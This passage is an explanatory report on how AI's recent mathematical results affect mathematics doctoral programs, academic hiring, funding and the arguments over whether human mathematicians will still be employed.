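Physics is a closer comparison. APS News (2026) reported that first-year graduate enrolment fell in autumn 2025. Funding and visas were the main reasons. In April 2025, researchers at the American Institute of Physics (AIP) had predicted a drop of about 13 percent. For autumn 2026, according to AIP, 55 percent of doctoral programs in physics and astronomy made fewer offers to international students, while about as many departments increased their offers to American students as reduced them.

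Grant cuts probably affect mathematics indirectly. Most of its doctoral students are paid to teach, so losing a grant does not directly remove their income. But when a university loses grants in medicine or engineering, it has less money for everything, including calculus teaching assistants.

AI can also affect jobs and doctoral places through federal budgets. Two people at the July congress pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. If that argument influenced a budget, AI would be part of the cause of the resulting university cuts, even if universities correctly blamed federal funding.

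### Job advertisements, grants and projections

A change in hiring will probably appear first in job advertisements. Most American mathematics departments advertise on MathJobs, a website run by the American Mathematical Society, usually in autumn for posts that start the following year. Suppose again that the country has 20,000 mathematics faculty and 3 percent leave each year. If departments left half of those 600 posts empty, advertisements would fall by 50 percent at once, but the number of faculty would fall by only 1.5 percent in a year. The change could take several years to show in a count of faculty.

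The autumn 2026 advertisements are too early to show much, however. Departments generally get permission to hire months before they advertise, so most of these posts come from budgets that universities set before the Navier–Stokes proof. Autumn 2027 will be the first hiring season in which deans have had time to react. Even then, a drop in advertisements could be due to either AI or university finances.

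Official projections are even less useful. The Bureau of Labor Statistics looks ten years ahead and relies heavily on past trends, and a projection from 2024 or 2025 starts before AI could do the work in question. It is a reasonable guide to how many teachers American colleges will need if little else changes, but that assumption is in dispute.

WashU's *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, a blog post from the university's mathematics department, argues that because academia changes slowly, the first real signal, a drop in graduate enrolment as students lose faith in the career, may be five to seven years away. The survey suggests that students have already begun to lose faith, but not that they have stopped enrolling. The blog post also argues that AI tutors threaten mathematics jobs more than AI provers do, because universities justify large departments by the calculus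 and statistics they teach to students of other subjects. It therefore treats first-year calculus enrolment as a better early warning than any measure of research. It expects the pressure to fall mainly on professors who teach these courses and publish solid but incremental papers, and the case for many of their jobs to weaken over the next 15 years.

Grants have changed in amount and purpose. The administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of mathematics, by 55 percent for the 2026 fiscal year. Miller and Smith say Congress appropriated adequate money but agencies were slow to hand it out. The NSF has also paid for a new institute at Carnegie Mellon University to help mathematicians reason with computers. In October the Simons Foundation, together with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $15 million for workshops, checking AI-assisted results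 and developing common rules. Mathematicians commenting on Tao's blog objected that this would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and that most of it would help the companies digest their own output. At $100,000 a year for salary and other costs, the whole sum would pay for 75 such postdocs, with nothing left for permanent posts.

Competition for posts may change even if their number does not. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* predicts that hiring committees will stop valuing work that machines can do easily. Howlett (2026), in *The summer AI ate math*, writes that a few months earlier any one of July's three big AI results would have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job. One survey respondent said that several papers their collaborators were writing had lost their value after this year's announcements. A candidate who has spent four years on such a paper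 loses out to other candidates, but the department still hires somebody, so the survey's respondents could be right that their own chances have worsened even if the number of posts stays the same.

### Mathematicians at AI companies

AI companies have also created new jobs for mathematicians. On 23 July, Jacob Tsimerman announced at the press conference for that year's Fields Medals that he was joining OpenAI. He will work on AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and he told Understanding AI that he wanted to draw other people into the field. He expects AI to be "robustly superhuman" at mathematicians' current work very soon.

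Alpöge's job at Anthropic includes using Claude on famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. With Claude's help, he has also solved an old puzzle about Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the results gives 0. Mathematicians believed that a grid with 668 rows existed but had never managed to build one. Alpöge found one and, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, announced it in a post of 24,000 plus and minus signs. At OpenAI, Bubeck does research and helped to organise an August meeting where about 40 mathematicians discussed what would be left for people to do. Others at OpenAI prepare manuscripts, steer models through formal proofs and pick the problems that agents attempt.

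Jobs for mathematicians at AI companies probably number far fewer than university posts. If these companies hired a total of 500 mathematicians, an invented figure, that would be equal to about 8 percent of the 6,450 people whose main activity was university research in 2023. The mathematicians whose moves make the news are also unusually accomplished. A Fields medallist who moves to OpenAI leaves a professorship that the university may not fill, and the vacancy does little to help a postdoc who has just failed to find a job.

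The companies may not need mathematicians for long, either. In July Dmitry Rybin, who runs a start-up, asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a conjecture about flows through networks and kept prodding it until it found a counterexample. In August Claude reached its new result on the zeta function at the request of an Anthropic employee, who mostly typed encouragement such as "keep going". WashU advises young mathematicians to work on the mathematics behind AI while companies still need people to find the flaws in their systems, and guesses that this need will last five to ten years. Models have improved so fast since early 2026 that even five years seems too high an estimate.

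### If AI were the cause, and if it were not

AI could shrink the profession by discouraging students or by leading universities and governments to fund fewer mathematicians. Either effect would look different in the figures from a general shortage of money.

| Figure | If AI were the main cause | If budgets were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of cuts in doctoral places | Most cuts come in admissions for autumn 2027 and later | Cuts begin in 2025 and follow university and federal budgets |
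| Mathematics compared with other subjects | Places fall much more than in physics or history | Places fall about as much, or less where departments rely little on grants |
| Applications from American students | They fall, even where places are available | They hold steady or rise while offers fall |
| Job advertisements | Posts for postdocs who mainly do research fall first, and spending on AI rises | Posts fall in most subjects at once |
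| Other countries | Places fall even where research budgets are stable | Places fall mainly in countries that cut budgets |
| When money returns | Programs stay small or closed | Programs reopen |

The admissions figures so far fit the right-hand column. The cuts began in 2025, they affected the humanities as well as the sciences, and American students applied for more places. George Washington's plan to reopen also fits. Dartmouth's was the only decision about a mathematics program that came after the Navier–Stokes proof, and seven to nine places are too few to show a trend.

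Applications for autumn 2027 will be a better test, because students are sending them in this winter, after the Riemann hypothesis. If applications from Americans fell 12 percent in mathematics and 4 percent in physics, the 8-point gap would be a first estimate of AI's effect on students' choices. It might be too low, since news about AI may also be discouraging physics students. A gap in offers would be harder to interpret, because physics depends much more on federal grants, and budget cuts alone would probably remove more places there than in mathematics. Both causes may also affect the same program, if a shortage of money closes it and AI gives the university a reason not to reopen it.

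## Who will train the next experts if AI solves the beginners' problems?

Even a department that keeps all its doctoral places has to find problems for its new students to work on. Advisers used to give them small open problems that nobody had found time to solve. AI now solves many of these within an hour or so, and it is unclear what beginners should practise on instead.

### Starter problems

Koberda and Kontorovich discuss how a five-year American doctorate usually went before AI. Kontorovich says the student spent two years on courses, reading and examinations, two years on research and about nine months writing a thesis. The defence was a fairly easy talk, because the adviser had already decided the work was good enough. The adviser's difficult decision was choosing a problem much earlier. The problem had to be new, so that solving it would count as research, but within reach of someone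 who had never done any.

Students learn most from a beginner's problem while they are stuck on it. A student might try a method from a recent paper, find that it fails, and have to work out whether a technical adjustment would fix it or the whole idea is wrong. Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, compares this to an apprenticeship. Through failed attempts and conversations with more experienced people, students learn to tell a strong argument from a weak one and a natural generalization from an artificial one. They need that judgement later to choose their own problems.

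Beginners had enough problems to work on because experts were busy. In *Centaur Math* (2026), a Computational Complexity blogger recalls reassuring students who worried about competing with leading theoretical computer scientists such as Richard Karp or Avi Wigderson. These experts had limited time, so a student could take a problem they had left alone or think about one for longer than they could. The blogger finds it hard to say the same about Claude and ChatGPT.

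### Gowers's experiment

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (8 May 2026), Timothy Gowers explains that many papers in combinatorics introduce a new quantity and raise more questions than their authors have time to think about. Some of those questions are easy, and solving one that is officially open greatly encourages a beginner. To test how well AI does on such problems, he gave ChatGPT several questions from a paper of this sort by Mel Nathanson.

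The questions concern the different sums produced by adding two members of a set of whole numbers, or one member to itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} gives seven sums, from 0 to 6, and {1, 2, 4, 8} gives ten. Those are the fewest and the most that four numbers can give. A set of k numbers gives between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2 sums, and every count in between is possible. Nathanson had shown that every one of these counts can be reached using numbers from 0 to 2^k − 1, and he asked whether a smaller range would do. For k = 20, his range runs up to 1,048,575.

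After 17 minutes, ChatGPT showed that a range up to some fixed multiple of k² is enough. For k = 20, k² is only 400. Nathanson's argument in effect uses powers of 2, which never give the same sum twice but grow very fast. ChatGPT replaced them with known sets that have the same property and grow much more slowly. Only the size of the multiple could be improved. For example, 20 numbers whose sums all differ give 210 sums, which must fit between 0 and twice the largest number, so the largest number must be at least 105.

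Gowers then asked about sums of three or more numbers, which are much harder. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already found a range that works, but it grows exponentially with k. The model reduced this to a fixed power of k in two stages. It took about 40 minutes to do the mathematics and 80 to write it up, and Gowers contributed no ideas. Rajagopal thought the result almost certainly correct. He considered the first stage routine, but the second used an idea that seemed original to him and that he would have been proud to find after a week or two. The range might still be reduced much further. By Rajagopal's calculation, the range for sums of three numbers grows at most as fast as the 270th power of k, but nobody has ruled out the third power.

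Gowers rated the result "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He did not consider it amazing, because it depended heavily on Rajagopal's ideas, but a doctoral student would have needed a good deal of time to absorb those ideas and see where to improve them. He concludes that advisers can no longer start students on gentle problems, because a contribution to mathematics now has to be something that AI can't prove.

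Gowers qualifies this in two ways. Students can use AI too, so they only need to prove something with its help that AI could not prove alone. Combinatorics is also unusually focused on stated problems. In other fields, people often start with a group of related ideas and see where they lead, and he did not know how well AI would tell interesting observations from dull ones. Since then, OpenAI's October manuscripts have shown that AI can also solve stated problems in geometry and algebra, but they provide little evidence about how well it does research that starts without a stated problem.

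A few days after Gowers's post, Haggstrom guessed that within six to twelve months any doctoral student in mathematics could produce an acceptable thesis in a week. The October results suggest that he was roughly right. The model succeeded about once in eleven attempts, so three results would take about 32 attempts, or just under 100 hours at three hours each. The chapters of a real thesis have to belong together, and the model was not on sale, but a student could choose easier problems than those on OpenAI's list.

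### What a thesis no longer proves

A student can still practise on a problem that AI has solved, or could solve. Kontorovich tells his students that using a forklift to lift weights at the gym would be silly, because the point is to get stronger. But people go to the gym for a few hours a week, whereas a doctoral student works for years, partly in the hope of proving something new and making a career of it. Gowers doubts that the satisfaction of solving a problem with a known answer justifies that much time.

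His better reason is that people who have solved hard problems themselves are likely to be better at solving problems with AI, much as good programmers get more out of AI coding tools. This was plausible in May, when AI still needed help with many problems, but if AI soon needs no help, it gives students less reason to struggle with hard problems themselves.

Koberda argues that a strong thesis also used to give other people reasonably good evidence of a student's technical skill, persistence and some independence. Now readers can't tell how much of the work the student did, which affects even students who never use AI. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, applies Tao's argument about proof scarcity to doctoral programs, which also developed around rewarding correct proofs.

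Kontorovich thinks the replacement is simple because, although a difficult piece of mathematics takes three to five years to absorb, listeners at a job talk can tell within three to five minutes when someone has not absorbed it. He would therefore change little about what students learn but have them answer questions about it aloud far more often.

### Proposals for doctoral programs

On 17 and 18 September 2026, 24 mathematicians from more than a dozen universities met at Harvard to discuss how doctoral programs should change, and heard from a panel of graduate students and postdocs (Harvard CMSA, *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI*, 2026). According to *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching* (Tang and Zhao, 2026), the group called for more in-person written and oral assessment and for programs to train students to use AI in their research. It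 offered these recommendations as a starting point for each department's own discussions.

In-person assessment would restore some of the evidence that a thesis used to provide. However, Koberda worries that oral exams may reward eloquence and favour native speakers. He suggests transparent standards and several examiners but admits these remedies are vague, and Kontorovich sees no way to remove such advantages completely. Kontorovich also disagrees with spending course time on AI, because he thinks students will learn to write prompts by themselves and should use their courses to learn mathematics.

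Koberda proposes that students alternate between independent work, without AI, and "augmented" work, with it. He distinguishes premature offloading, handing a task to AI before learning to do it, from productive offloading, handing it over afterward. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, turns similar ideas into rules for programs. Oral examinations would test whether students have mastered the work they hand in, some tasks would require judgement about proofs or definitions, and the rules on AI would vary with the setting. He advises departments not to rely on software meant to detect AI writing.

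Some supervisors have already set their own rules. Rivera (2026), in *Statement on AI usage for PhD students*, requires his students at Purdue University to disclose whether and how they use AI, because he believes mathematical maturity comes from enduring confusion and following dead ends. A group of geometers takes a firmer position in Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), accepting AI as a tool but saying that mathematicians must never let it decide which questions are important or which results are interesting.

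Working without AI puts students at a disadvantage that none of these rules removes. A student who spends a year on a problem by hand may see someone else post an AI proof of it before they finish, and will in any case have fewer papers than students who used AI throughout. A second Harvard meeting, on 22 and 23 October, addressed this problem. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommend giving credit for independent proofs and partial progress even when AI has produced overlapping work. They also suggest that departments might let job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements for now. A year without AI would be much less risky if hiring committees adopted these ideas, but a single department can't protect its own students this way because they apply for jobs elsewhere.

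### What calculators and chatbots do to learning

Since pocket calculators arrived, schools have had to decide when students should work without a machine. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies of schoolchildren. They found that when teachers added calculators to ordinary lessons, average students' pencil-and-paper skills improved in every grade except the fourth, where sustained use seemed to hold them back.

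Dessart later supervised the doctoral thesis of Aimee Ellington, who repeated the analysis with newer research. Her thesis, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), combined 53 studies, and the version she published in 2003 covered 54. Students' calculation and problem-solving skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but the students did no worse than those who had never used them.

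The best-known experiment with AI, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), had a less reassuring result. It involved nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books, notes or AI. The researchers randomly assigned classes to three groups for the practice. One group had only their textbooks and notes, another also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and the third had a version that gave hints instead of answers and used teachers' notes on common mistakes.

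| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

If the students without AI averaged 60 on the exam, for example, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 50. Dolan (2026) explains in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that many of them had used it as a "crutch", simply asking for the answers. The hints prevented most of the harm, but even students who did more than twice as well in practice gained nothing on the exam.

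A June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, raises a similar concern about word problems. FutureEd, an education think tank, sees it as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that learning requires, though one study can't show how common this is.

The calculator and chatbot studies can be reconciled by looking at how much of the work each tool does. A student using a calculator on a word problem still has to decide what to calculate, while an ordinary chatbot can do the whole problem. For a doctoral student, asking AI to search the literature or run a computation is closer to using a calculator, and asking it for the proof is closer to what the Turkish students did.

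The size of the effect probably does not carry over to doctoral students. They are adults who chose the subject, they work on a problem for months rather than minutes, and they most need judgement, which school exams don't measure. The chatbot in Turkey also got about half the practice problems wrong. AI is now right far more often, which makes its answers more useful but gives students less reason to check them.

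The danger that students won't notice the harm is more likely to carry over. Kontorovich believes that students can easily tell whether they are using AI to learn or to avoid learning, while Koberda thinks this takes training. The Turkish study supports Koberda, since the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Kontorovich's own experience also supports Koberda. He can quickly tell when a doctoral student has copied an AI's argument, because the student has not considered the basic questions he asks at their next meeting.

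Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on doctoral students. Departments could run one by randomly assigning new students to spend their first research year with or without AI, then asking both groups two years later to find flaws in AI-written proofs. The experiment would take three years and several departments, because few departments admit enough students on their own. For now, departments have to set their rules on AI use without this evidence.

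### Who pays to train experts?

Koberda argues that people still need training mainly because somebody has to judge what AI produces. A person with little knowledge can get a sophisticated argument out of an AI, but may need years of training to find a mistake in it. He compares mathematicians to airline pilots, who still supervise the autopilot and take over when something goes wrong.

Lean weakens this argument, but only where a complete formal proof exists and someone has checked its statement. A harder problem for Koberda is that his argument doesn't establish how many experts society needs. A few hundred people, far fewer than do research now, might be enough to check the most important results. The comparison with pilots is also imperfect, because the law requires airlines to have them, while a company that uses AI for mathematics doesn't have to employ a mathematician.

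Even if society needs about as many experts as it trains today, no single university has to train them. Suppose 100 departments each admit eight doctoral students a year. By the Dartmouth professor's estimate, a department that stops admitting students saves about $4 million on each year's intake. It can still hire from the other 99, which produce 792 graduates a year instead of 800. Every other department could reason the same way, and if they all stopped admitting students, there would soon be no new graduates to hire.

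Universities have always been able to save money like this, because most of their doctoral graduates take jobs elsewhere. They trained students anyway, partly because students teach introductory courses cheaply, help professors with research and add to a department's reputation. AI could reduce the first two benefits by tutoring undergraduates and proving the lemmas that professors used to give to students. The net cost to a department of training the same number of people would then rise. D'Agostino argues that mathematics needs more small programs like Dartmouth's as AI changes the field. That may be true of mathematics as a whole even if closing the program saves Dartmouth money.

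The damage would also take a long time to show. If every department stopped admitting students in 2027, those already enrolled would keep graduating until about 2032, and postdocs could fill vacancies for a few years after that. If 3 percent of the faculty then left each year without being replaced, it would take about 23 more years to lose half of them. By then the remaining professors would be old, and most would not have supervised a student in decades.

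### Could the tradition break?

Koberda worries most that training will collapse, or at least be interrupted for so long that people can't recover a culture of doing mathematics. He imagines universities deciding that they don't need mathematicians, funding agencies agreeing, and powerful people in technology declaring most intellectual work obsolete. Litt (2026) takes a similar view in *A beginning for mathematics*, although he is fairly enthusiastic about using AI in research. He expects mathematicians to avoid a future in which human understanding stalls, but thinks such a future is plausibly the default if universities don't adapt.

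Kontorovich replies that some universities will make bad decisions, but that the others will visibly do better. He compares this to the arguments about eighty years ago over whether children still needed to learn their times tables once machines could multiply. In his view, the children who skipped them visibly did worse than those who learned them. He expects universities that keep their mathematics departments to attract students and show the value of expertise, as long as "not everyone at the same time" decides to close theirs. Koberda answers that the argument depends heavily on this condition, and that the tradition might break during the decades it would take to see the results.

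The research on calculators doesn't settle whether Kontorovich is right about times tables, because it mostly tested calculators alongside ordinary teaching, not instead of it. His analogy has a more serious weakness. When a child never learns the times tables, the child is the one harmed, so parents and teachers can see the mistake. But a university that stops training doctoral students can hire people trained at other universities, so for many years it may look better run than they do. His argument therefore gives universities a good reason to employ experts but much less reason to train them.

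A shortage of experts would eventually correct some of this. Universities would have to pay them more, so more students would want to train, perhaps even at their own expense as medical and law students do. This would work only while enough experienced mathematicians remained to teach them.

Whether universities all cut doctoral places at the same time depends on whether they decide independently. Kontorovich wants each university president to decide separately rather than follow a government order. But presidents facing the same pressures can make the same choice without an order, as happened with the cuts in American doctoral places for autumn 2026. News about AI also reaches all of them at once. Other countries are a better safeguard, because their budgets don't usually fall in the same year, and a mathematical tradition that weakened in the United States could survive in China or Europe.

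When everyone benefits from something that nobody wants to pay for, the usual remedy is to share the cost. The mathematicians at the October summit asked both funding agencies and universities to give priority to training and supporting students. In the United States, the agency funding would mostly have to come from the National Science Foundation, whose budget is under threat. Kontorovich believes that training would survive even without any outside funding, because students would still pay to learn from people. But doctoral students usually pay no tuition and need an income for five years.

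## If AI proved theorems better than anyone, who would still pay for human mathematicians?

Sharing the cost of doctoral training makes sense only if somebody will want to employ the graduates. That is hardest to argue if AI becomes better than people at every part of research, which several prominent mathematicians expect to happen soon.

### The case for replacement

Jacob Tsimerman ended his Fields Medal lecture in July by predicting that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. His forecast covered new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs, so if he is right, people would keep none of the research tasks that others expect them to. Klainerman (2026) reports the forecast in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and argues against it.

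A week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that if he ever proved another theorem, it would be for enjoyment or edification and not because anyone needed him to. Aaronson, who is at the University of Texas at Austin, no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about careers. Ken Ono, in a warning to students at Berkeley reported by Quanta Magazine, left open the possibility that their profession would survive but be very different from what they expected.

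Tsimerman has joined OpenAI and Ono works for an AI start-up, so both have some interest in people expecting a lot of AI. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, stood to gain if AI fell short. In March 2025 he bet, at odds of three to one, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own, at a comparable cost, that were as good as the best few of 2025. By early 2026 he expected to lose the bet.

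Pessimists about the future of human mathematicians have also made better forecasts this year than optimists. Bessis (2026), in *Beyond the theorem economy*, recalls a "nuclear scenario" he published in April, in which an AI company would prove the Riemann hypothesis within a year, in two million lines of Lean. The proof came about seven months later, in 17 million lines. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a dinner on 19 November, the day before Alpöge announced his AI proof, at which someone asked whether such a proof was still several years away.

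This record is a good reason to take Tsimerman seriously about proofs. It is weaker evidence about conjectures and definitions, because all these forecasts were about AI's success on problems that people had already stated.

### Is inventing concepts different from proving theorems?

Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician who works on black holes, calls Tsimerman's forecast irresponsible. He thinks it wrongly assumes that the point of mathematics is to prove theorems, when proofs are only how mathematicians confirm their discoveries. His best example is the work of Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois on equations.

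The quadratic formula solves any equation of degree two using arithmetic and a square root, and longer formulas that also use cube roots solve every equation of degree three or four. In 1824 Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Galois then explained why by studying the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions that keep every algebraic relation between them true. These rearrangements form a group, and its structure determines whether the equation can be solved with arithmetic and roots. His theory distinguishes x⁵ − 2 = 0, which can be solved with a fifth root, from x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, which has no solution of this kind. Few people now read Abel's proof, but groups transformed algebra and became fundamental to the rest of mathematics and to physics.

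Klainerman expects AI to do well at work like Abel's, where a field already supplies the question, the concepts and most of the methods. He doubts it can do what Galois did. Language models learn mostly from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced the ideas. Training also needs a target, and he asks what the target would have been for discovering algebra, calculus or quantum mechanics.

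He is unimpressed by the Navier–Stokes proof for a related reason. It uses a specially designed force, and he thinks the resulting flows are unphysical and probably unstable, so we learn little about real fluids from them. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth for all but exceptional starting conditions, which neither people nor AI can yet settle. That may be the better question, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of the problem explicitly allowed an outside force, and a weakness in the question is not evidence about the abilities of the system that answered it.

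Klainerman wrote when AI had only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and later results are a test of his view. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant on 23 November, and OpenAI released its own later that day. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of an n × n grid is fairly quick to calculate, but Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. Both proofs establish this, Anthropic's with a slightly stronger bound, but neither bound is close to 2ⁿ, which is roughly the number of operations the best known method takes.

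The newest results fit Klainerman's description of what AI has done, since the Riemann hypothesis and Valiant's conjecture were both famous problems that people had stated long before. The results fit his explanation less well. Alpöge credits Claude, not himself, with the long chain of theta lifts that made the proof of the Riemann hypothesis work. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, says the systems he has used are "already producing beautiful new ideas" and not only carrying out arguments that a strong researcher would already understand.

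Nobody can tell yet whether these ideas are like Abel's or like Galois's, because that depends on what other people do with them. Galois's main papers did not appear in print until 1846, 14 years after he died. A few-weeks-old chain of theta lifts could turn out to be a trick for one theorem or the start of a subject. Klainerman has identified something AI has not clearly done, but he has not shown that AI is unable to do it.

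Even if he is right, his reply is a better defense of mathematics than of mathematicians' jobs. Very few mathematicians have done anything like what Galois did. Most spend their careers extending theories that others began, and they would lose their jobs if AI took over that work.

Klainerman says that if AI made proofs easier to produce, more people could work on concepts. He and his colleagues have proved that certain black holes are stable in papers that run to well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows why the result is true. He would welcome an AI that finished his proofs, because digesting them could lead to new questions and a broader theory. This is a believable account of how a senior professor might spend his time, but it assumes that his university will keep paying him and that AI won't soon do the digesting too.

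### Granting that AI does everything better

Koberda and Kontorovich avoid the dispute about AI's limits by conceding every point in it. They grant the Solved Axiom, that AI needs no human help to solve problems. They also grant that AI explains its results better than any person, poses better questions, runs its own research program and is a more knowledgeable and patient teacher.

The Doom Premise is that if AI proved theorems better than anyone, nobody would want human research mathematicians or their expertise. Two other gloomy predictions are the Training Premise, that nobody will want to study mathematics at university or for a doctorate, and the Funding Premise, that public agencies, charities and companies will stop paying for human research. Kontorovich argues against the Doom and Training Premises but is willing to grant the Funding Premise, because he wants an argument that doesn't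 depend on sponsors.

He starts from the claim that people who can think deeply and at length live richer lives, though not necessarily wealthier ones. Studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to do this, so some people will want to study it even if AI has nothing left to learn from them. Most of them will want to learn from other people, and will pay institutions that employ human experts. Demand for human expertise will therefore continue, which contradicts the Doom Premise. Some people will have to train to replace those experts, which contradicts the Training Premise.

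The argument depends on three assumptions, to which Koberda adds a fourth.

| Axiom | Content | Support | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Most people who want to learn deep mathematics want to learn it from people | Remote schooling was unpopular in the pandemic, and online courses flopped | A future AI might make people feel better understood than other people do |
| Value | People capable of deep, extended thought have richer lives | None; Kontorovich knows no more basic reason for it | If AI thinks better, people may find fulfilment elsewhere |
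| Training | Pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think deeply | Abraham Lincoln studied Euclid to learn what it means to demonstrate something | Other subjects may do as well, with less frustration |
| Epistemic | People must understand important subjects well enough to judge what AI does | Koberda's conviction that people should be able to think for themselves | It is about what ought to happen, so it doesn't show that anyone will pay for it |

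The conclusion depends most on the Learning Axiom. If AI is the better teacher, the only reason left to pay a human teacher is that people like human company. Universities offer better evidence of this than remote schooling does. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that students still attend classes, even though they have long had excellent texts and lectures online, and more recently AI tutors. But attendance alone doesn't show how much students value human teachers, because they also go to university for a degree and for each other's company.

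Koberda also thinks that a preference for human teachers may not be enough, because students don't make all the decisions. He mentions that the University of Chicago reportedly considered replacing much of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT, though it apparently did not do so. Kontorovich asks why anyone would pay Chicago's tuition to learn French from a chatbot. He expects universities that try it to lose students, while Koberda wants safeguards for human teaching before that happens.

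The evidence for the Training Axiom is Lincoln's recollection that he went home and stayed there until he could prove any proposition in the six books of Euclid at sight. Someone willing to do that was probably a formidable lawyer already. The good careers of people with mathematics doctorates raise the same problem, because the subject attracts people who reason well to begin with. A university could learn more by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place on a mathematics course with those who narrowly missed one, and testing both groups' reasoning years later.

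Koberda's main objection is to the Value Axiom. He doesn't see why people would choose mathematics for their enrichment if AI had already explored all of it, since much of the training is unpleasant and inefficient. He proposes making the Epistemic Axiom the foundation, because people who must be able to judge AI's work have a reason to learn to think. Kontorovich accepts this because the Value Axiom then follows. But this changes his argument from a prediction about what people will freely choose to a claim about what they should preserve, and people regularly decline to pay for things they ought to have.

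The conclusion also doesn't imply that many mathematicians would be employed, since a single good department would be enough to refute the Doom Premise. Kontorovich expects more demand for mathematicians than there is today, but he deliberately leaves this out of the argument. Koberda thinks the argument shows that human understanding will remain valuable, but is still "quite pessimistic" about whether institutions will pay for it.

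People who want a doctorate for its own sake might still support some human mathematicians as advisers. *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* (Saunders, 2026) cites a federal count of about 2,000 American doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics. If each takes five years, about 10,000 students are enrolled at a time, enough for 2,000 advisers with five students each. By this rough calculation, if half as many people wanted a doctorate for its own sake, they would need 1,000 advisers, though most doctoral students in these fields now receive an income instead of paying tuition.

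Undergraduates could support far more posts, but the argument doesn't cover the many who take calculus because an engineering or economics degree requires it. If engineering schools decided that AI had made the calculus requirement pointless, many teaching posts would disappear even if every axiom in the table were true.

The jobs that survived would not necessarily be research jobs. Kontorovich's ideal professor understands a lot of difficult mathematics and can answer probing questions about it aloud. She could meet that standard by mastering theorems proved by AI, without ever proving a new one herself.

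### Understanding as the goal

Many mathematicians say that the purpose of research has always been human understanding, so a machine could not take it over. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist and director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, says that mathematics "can only thrive in a community of human mathematicians" (quoted in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*).

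On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists issued a joint statement making a similar argument. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. They object that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark and rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work, when the primary goal is "conceptual understanding and insight". More than 7,000 people signed within a week.

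Of the reasons to pay mathematicians, human understanding holds up best under the Solved Axiom, because an AI can understand a theorem perfectly without any person understanding it. But several critics doubt that the profession has ever put understanding first. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists about the companies, but says that mathematicians have not looked after students and ideas either.

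Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, discusses a petition's warning that AI might force people to abandon projects when a model proved the same result first. He asks, "Forced by whom?" If departments rewarded understanding, a second proof with new insights would still help its author's career. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) observes that mathematicians have never agreed on whether their value to society lies in understanding, truth, beauty or usefulness.

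Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects to the medallists' idea of understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept the proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, though it runs to thousands of pages and no one person can fully absorb it. He expects groups of people to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. If he is right, the case for employing mathematicians is stronger, because interpreting a proof as a group takes more of them.

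The number of jobs that understanding AI mathematics would support depends on how much of it people want to absorb. Suppose each of OpenAI's 372 October results took three specialists four months to understand. That is 372 years of work. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at about 8,000, so the work would occupy about 5 percent of them for a year. If companies released as many results every month, keeping up would take more than half of these mathematicians. But nobody has to keep up, and readers may well decide that most of the results can wait.

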